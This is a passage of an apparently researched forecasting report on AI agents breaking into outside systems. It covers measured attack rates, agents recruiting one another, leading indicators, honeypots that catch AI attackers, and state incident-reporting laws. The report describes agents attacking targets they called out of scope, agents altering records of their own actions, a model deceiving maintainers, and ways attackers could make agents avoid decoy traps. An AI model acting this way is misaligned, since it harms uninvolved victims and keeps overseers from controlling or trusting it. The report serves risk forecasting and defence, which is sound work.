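The result depends heavily on the starting model, because Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly. A switch from Opus 4.8, which did severe harm in 39% of runs, to Opus 5, which did so in 31%, would leave incidents 3.7 times as common. A switch to Opus 5 from Opus 4.6, which did severe harm in 21% of runs, would leave them 6.8 times as common.

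There are also reasons to expect a smaller increase. Anthropic reduced the rate from 82% to 33% within a few months, and two more reductions of that size in the same year would leave incidents at about a third of their original number. The number of runs may also grow more slowly than capacity, since companies may use the added capacity for longer runs or larger models. And r is often the easiest part to change, because testers can reduce it sharply without improving the model, by checking that tasks are solvable and cutting off internet access.

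On the other hand, s is likely to rise as agents become more skilled. If s doubled in the first example, incidents would be 3.7 times as common instead of 1.9 times.

### Agents that influence one another

The model's biggest weakness is that it treats each run as a separate event. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that more than 50 agents had joined the first message board within three hours, so the group doubled about every half hour.

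Epidemiologists use a simple calculation for this kind of spread. Suppose each attacking agent draws in m others on average. If m is below 1, each independent start leads to

1/(1 − m)

attacking agents in total, so m = 0.5 gives two and m = 0.9 gives ten. If m is above 1, the attack can keep growing until it runs out of agents to recruit or someone stops it. The attack on Hugging Face was clearly above 1 at its peak. The chance of an attack, a, then depends on what other agents are doing, and a value measured on agents working alone will be far too low.

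Influence also changes how incidents are spread over time. Suppose the forecast is an average of 700 attacking runs a year. If they happen independently, a year without any is practically impossible. If they come in groups of 700, there is one group a year on average, and the chance of a year with none is e⁻¹, or 37%. A year without attacks would then be only weak evidence that the danger had passed.

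Separate runs can also influence one another. Later agents in AISI's test reused what an earlier agent had left on GitHub, so the ranges in the table of measured rates are too narrow.

The formula also counts attacks that no one notices, so to predict reported incidents, a forecaster has to multiply its result by the chance of detection. That chance may be low, since neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

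### Which kinds of attack the model can date

Directed attacks are already common, so there is no need to forecast when they will start. Their number depends mainly on how many people want to attack. Forecasts of delegated target choice depend above all on how often people give agents a broad offensive aim. AI companies might be able to count such requests on their own services, but nobody can count them on privately run models.

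The model is most useful for out-of-scope targeting. At least six separate incidents took place in security tests between January and July 2026: Anthropic's four, the attack on Hugging Face and the one at AISI. That is a rate λ of about 0.86 a month. The chance of at least one more within t months is

1 − e^(−λt),

which comes to 99% for six months if nothing changes. But testers have changed a great deal since July. If better isolation and monitoring have cut the rate to a tenth, an invented figure, the chance is about 40%. The estimate covers security tests only, and it counts each incident once, however many agents took part.

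The model cannot yet predict when agents will start choosing their own targets, because no agent is known to have broken into an outside organisation without being given an offensive task. If OpenAI's replay of its staff's tasks contained no such break-in, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the rate, about 1 in 18,000 ordinary coding tasks. If people run 100 million such tasks a year, the expected number of break-ins could be anything from zero to about 5,500 a year.

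Larger tests of ordinary work would narrow this range very slowly. To show that fewer than one break-in a year is likely, testers would need about 300 million runs without one. Measuring r and a separately would take far fewer runs. If only one task in 10,000 is risky, those 100 million tasks contain 10,000 risky ones. Testers could create the risky situation on purpose and reach the same conclusion from about 30,000 runs without an attack, provided that the agents did not recognise the test.

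## Indicators that would show the shift coming

Nobody has published a large test of how often agents break into outside systems when they get stuck on ordinary work. Until someone does, forecasters need indicators that change before such break-ins become common.

A useful leading indicator changes before the shift happens. Testers can measure it the same way each time, so a new reading reflects a change in the agents and not in the test. It should also be hard to game, because a company that trains its model on the test lowers the reading without reducing the danger. Forecasters need to know how often the indicator crosses its threshold when no shift is under way, which is its false-alarm rate.

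False alarms matter most when the event is rare. Suppose a forecaster gives a shift a probability π before looking at the indicator. If h is the chance of an alarm when a shift is under way and f the chance of one when it isn't, the probability after an alarm is

hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π)).

If the shift has a prior probability (π) of 5%, and an indicator has a hit rate (h) of 80% and a false-alarm rate (f) of 10%, an alarm raises the probability of the shift to about 30%. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, an alarm raises it to about 81%.

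No indicator of how agents choose targets has a known false-alarm rate. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that even with a low rate, almost every alarm could be false, because known incidents are so rare. The first pass flagged about 1.9% of the transcripts, or roughly 9 million, for signs of internet access, but only seven runs contained a known incident. If the first pass had been used to find attacks, almost all of its flags would have been false alarms, even though it left about 98% of transcripts unflagged.

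### Ten indicators and their thresholds

The thresholds below are judgement calls, and no agency has adopted them. In the capability and opportunity rows, the threshold marks the point at which a straying agent could do much more damage or many more agents could stray. Those readings alone can't show that agents have begun to choose their own targets.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Reading that would mark a shift | Main weakness |
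|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a foothold | Not measured; agents on Zero Energy started with more access than AISI intended | Entry from outside in at least half of 20 runs | Simulated networks may be easier than real ones |
| Success against defended targets | 52% for GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's evasion tests; AISI's ranges had no security team | Complete attacks in at least half of runs against a live team | Depends on the team's skill |
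| Cost per success | About $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Under $17, a tenfold fall | Leaves out the cost of finding a target |
| Out-of-scope attacks when the task is solvable | No clean measurement | Above 1% of runs | A solvable task may still defeat the model |
| Out-of-scope attacks when scope is stated | 8% for GPT-6 Astra in AISI's most provocative scenarios | Above 1% in scenarios not chosen to provoke | Models may recognise the test |
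| Attacks on targets the model says are real | Six of seven models in AISI's reruns | The same result in runs that start before any attack | A model's stated beliefs are unreliable |
| Break-ins during work unrelated to security | None confirmed at an outside organisation | One, with a full record of the run | Victims often fail to notice |
| Long-running agents with open internet access | No public count; capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year | Growth that outpaces the fall in attack rates | Capacity is a poor proxy for access |
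| Capable open-weight models without safeguards | 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in October | One of them completes Zero Energy | Nobody can count private users |
| Agents caught by decoy systems | Several; the clearest case was a directed attack | An agent whose instructions name no victim | Decoys catch only attackers that find them |

Watching ten indicators raises the chance of a false alarm. If each had a 2% chance of one every month, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 91%. Waiting for the same indicator to cross its threshold two months in a row would cut that to roughly 4%, if the errors were independent. They may not be, since a faulty grader can repeat the same error every month.

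### Break-ins during ordinary work

The most informative single indicator would be a confirmed break-in by an AI agent during work unrelated to security, because the agent would clearly have chosen the target itself. This indicator is based on two of OpenAI's training runs from May 2026, the spreadsheet task and the search for a protein file. Before July, outsiders would have counted no such break-ins, although OpenAI had two near misses in its records.

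The true reading may be higher than the table shows. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Reuters has tied OpenAI to another incident, in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local doesn't report what task the agents had. If they were doing ordinary work, agents had already crossed this threshold two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If they were taking part in a security test, the incident belongs with the summer's out-of-scope attacks.

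Attempted break-ins would give an earlier warning than completed ones. In a test where a bicycle shop's agent needs pictures that are behind a supplier's login, testers could count how often the agent tries to get past the login, whether or not it succeeds. Even a weak agent can try, so this count could rise before agents have the skill to do damage. Anthropic's coding scenario is similar, but the agent in it attacks its own operator's system.

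Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), quoting Wired, describes a new Anthropic test called Siren that puts agents in realistic simulations designed to tempt them into misbehaving. If Anthropic ran the same scenarios on every new model and published the results, forecasters could track changes from one model to the next instead of relying on single results.

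### Attacks despite a stated limit

Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it anyway, so an obvious indicator is the share of runs in which agents cross a stated limit.

AISI and Anthropic built their tests for this behavior after the July attack, but they have since run them on older models, which shows roughly what a forecaster would have seen in the spring. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, did severe harm in 21% of runs of Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario, which would have been a clear warning five months before the attack. But the same model never attacked in Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, and GPT-5.5 never attempted a full attack in AISI's simulations. A forecaster who ran only one of these tests could have seen a clear warning or no warning, depending on the test.

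Testers need to run several varied scenarios on unreleased models as well as public ones. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an unreleased research model, so even a perfect test of public models could have missed this behavior.

An attack on an uninvolved third party would be most convincing if the task were solvable and the limits were clear, because critics attribute the results of the summer's tests to impossible tasks and vague limits. Such attacks are probably rare, so testers would need hundreds of runs to detect them.

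### Targets the model says are real

This indicator would show how much it could help to label tests more clearly, because labels do little to stop an agent that attacks targets it recognises as real. It is based on the case of Claude Opus 4.7, which, when asked, usually said that the company it was attacking was real.

Anthropic had the evidence in its files before July 2026. In the January incident, an early Opus 4.6 entered an outsider's machine and never described its surroundings as simulated. Because nobody had looked, Anthropic did not find that transcript until August, and the indicator would have stayed at zero for seven months.

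Most of the models in AISI's reruns continued an attack that they said would harm real people. This would cross the threshold if the attack had not already been under way when the reruns began. The gap between what the models said and what they did also varied with the wording of the question. To make results comparable, testers would have to fix the questions in advance and ask them to a copy of the model, so that asking doesn't change the run.

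### Entry from outside

Capability indicators have a worse record as warnings. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. A forecaster tracking only that test would have seen a score of zero while test agents were breaking into real organisations. Many of those agents needed little more than exposed credentials.

The forecast would still change if an agent could break into a well-protected network from outside, without an existing foothold. Agents that depend on leaked passwords mostly threaten careless organisations. An agent with this ability would threaten careful ones too, and attempts that now fail at the login page could succeed.

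Open-weight models would then spread the skill to people who run agents that no company filters or monitors. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models lag by 6 to 7 months, one of similar ability would come out in March or April 2027, or later if they fall further behind.

### What decoy systems have caught

Outside laboratories, the most direct way to detect AI attackers is a decoy system, or honeypot. It looks like a poorly protected computer but has no legitimate users, so almost anyone who tries to get in is an intruder.

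*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built to detect AI agents. The decoy uses two checks: it contains text meant to change an AI model's behaviour, which an ordinary script would ignore, and it times the visitor's replies. *Hunting for AI Hackers* reports that after three months the decoy had logged 7.6 million interactions, with seven visitors passing the first check and one passing both. By December 2025, the organisation's dashboard showed 16.6 million interactions, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed.

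The decoy recorded about 0.9 potential agents per million interactions in the first three months and 0.8 per million afterwards. It therefore showed no growth through 2025, the year of the espionage campaign that used Claude. The operators of that campaign had picked their victims by name and had no reason to visit a random decoy. The first check may also detect fewer agents over time as developers train models to ignore hidden instructions, so the count could drop even if attacks were rising.

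*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, describes stronger bait, including planted data that exposes AI attackers and traps that keep an agent in a loop. But attackers can train or instruct their agents to avoid known traps, so defenders would have to keep changing the traps, and each change makes new counts harder to compare with old ones.

Decoys caught more in 2026. Amazon runs a network of tens of thousands of them, and one posed as a server that connects AI models to outside tools. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that a visitor took 348 milliseconds to read the descriptions of the fake tools and pick the one that seemed to return cloud credentials. It tried the credentials within ten seconds, then carried out 94 actions with almost no human help, one every eight seconds on average. The choice among unfamiliar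 tools is better evidence of an AI than the speed, since scripts are fast too.

Faisal also cites an 800% rise in attacks on AI software during the year. That figure classifies attacks by their target, so it doesn't show how many of the attackers were AI agents.

A decoy of this kind records only what an attacker does after arriving. It can't show whether a person gave the agent the address or the agent found it, which is the fact a forecaster most needs. A decoy that poses as an AI model can provide evidence of this, because attackers who think they have found a free model send it their work, including the instructions.

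Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a network of such decoys, which recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts in 2026. In one case, someone used a decoy to run an autonomous hacking agent against a real French online shop. The instructions told the agent to keep going for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission, though repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was steering it. This was a directed attack because a person had chosen the shop as the target. In another case, a coding agent's session revealed a scanner that searched the internet for AI gateways (software that routes requests between AI models). This is closer to ordinary mass scanning than to an agent choosing its own victim.

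Zenity sells protection based on these findings, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Its method also misses attackers who pay for a model or run their own. Even so, instructions captured this way are the best available field evidence of who chose a target. Instructions with only a broad criminal aim would suggest that the attacker delegated the choice of target to the agent, and an attack without any offensive instructions would suggest that the agent initiated the targeting itself.

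### Threat reports and incident databases

Threat reports from AI companies can also show the instructions behind an attack, because the company that runs the model has the whole conversation. Anthropic's cases from 2026 are detailed enough to place several operations on the four-level scale. But companies choose which cases to publish and have no standard way of counting how targets were chosen, so a rise in published cases could mean more attacks, better detection or a decision to include more cases.

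Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage and company disclosures, so they have the same gaps as those sources. No database would have included the January incident until Anthropic found it. Hugging Face's report alone wouldn't have been enough to classify the attack, because only OpenAI's records showed that the agents had chosen the target themselves.

### What California and New York require companies to report

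Two state laws could in principle fill this gap by making developers report incidents. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight
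- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same four categories (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

Neither law exempts tests in general. SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only when the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", so a security test that killed someone would count as an incident. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which makes the exception sound broader than it is.

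None of the summer's test incidents caused injuries or losses on that scale, which leaves only the deception category. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the attack on Hugging Face fits. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that the test, which measured hacking skill, was arguably not designed to elicit deception. The hardest requirement to meet seemed to be a material increase in catastrophic risk. They wrote in July, before investigators showed that some agents had altered records of their own actions. That finding strengthens the case for deception but does little to show that catastrophic risk materially increased.

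The other incidents fit less well, because the law counts only deception against the developer. Anthropic found no sign of such deception in its four cases, and in AISI's test Mythos 5 deceived the maintainers of an open-source project.

California officials reached a similar conclusion. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later said the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That describes the law fairly, but it means an agent could choose and break into a real company without creating a duty to tell the state.

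An earlier, broader bill from the New York State Senate covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including some autonomous behaviour by a model. The attack on Hugging Face might well have qualified. But the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, less than four months before the attack, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this version aligned key definitions with California's.

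The reporting deadlines are stricter than the definitions of an incident. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so neither deadline applies to an attack nobody has noticed. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack a day after connecting it to them. Anthropic published its first three incidents about six days after finding them, which would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

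Forecasters would learn little even from an incident that did qualify for reporting. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the reports are exempt from New York's public records law, and California has a similar exemption. Both states will publish only anonymised totals, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Members of the public, including victims such as Hugging Face, can also file a report, but the states don't have to review it.

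Pressure to widen the rules is growing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules on 18 September in response to alarm over the incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) argues that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

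Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, including those involving unreleased models. A broader duty would produce more paperwork and could discourage companies from looking for problems, so they suggest periodic, confidential reports for less urgent cases. The contents of the reports would also need to change. California's form has fields for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. It has no fields for the agent's task, whether the task was solvable, the limits in the instructions or who chose the target.
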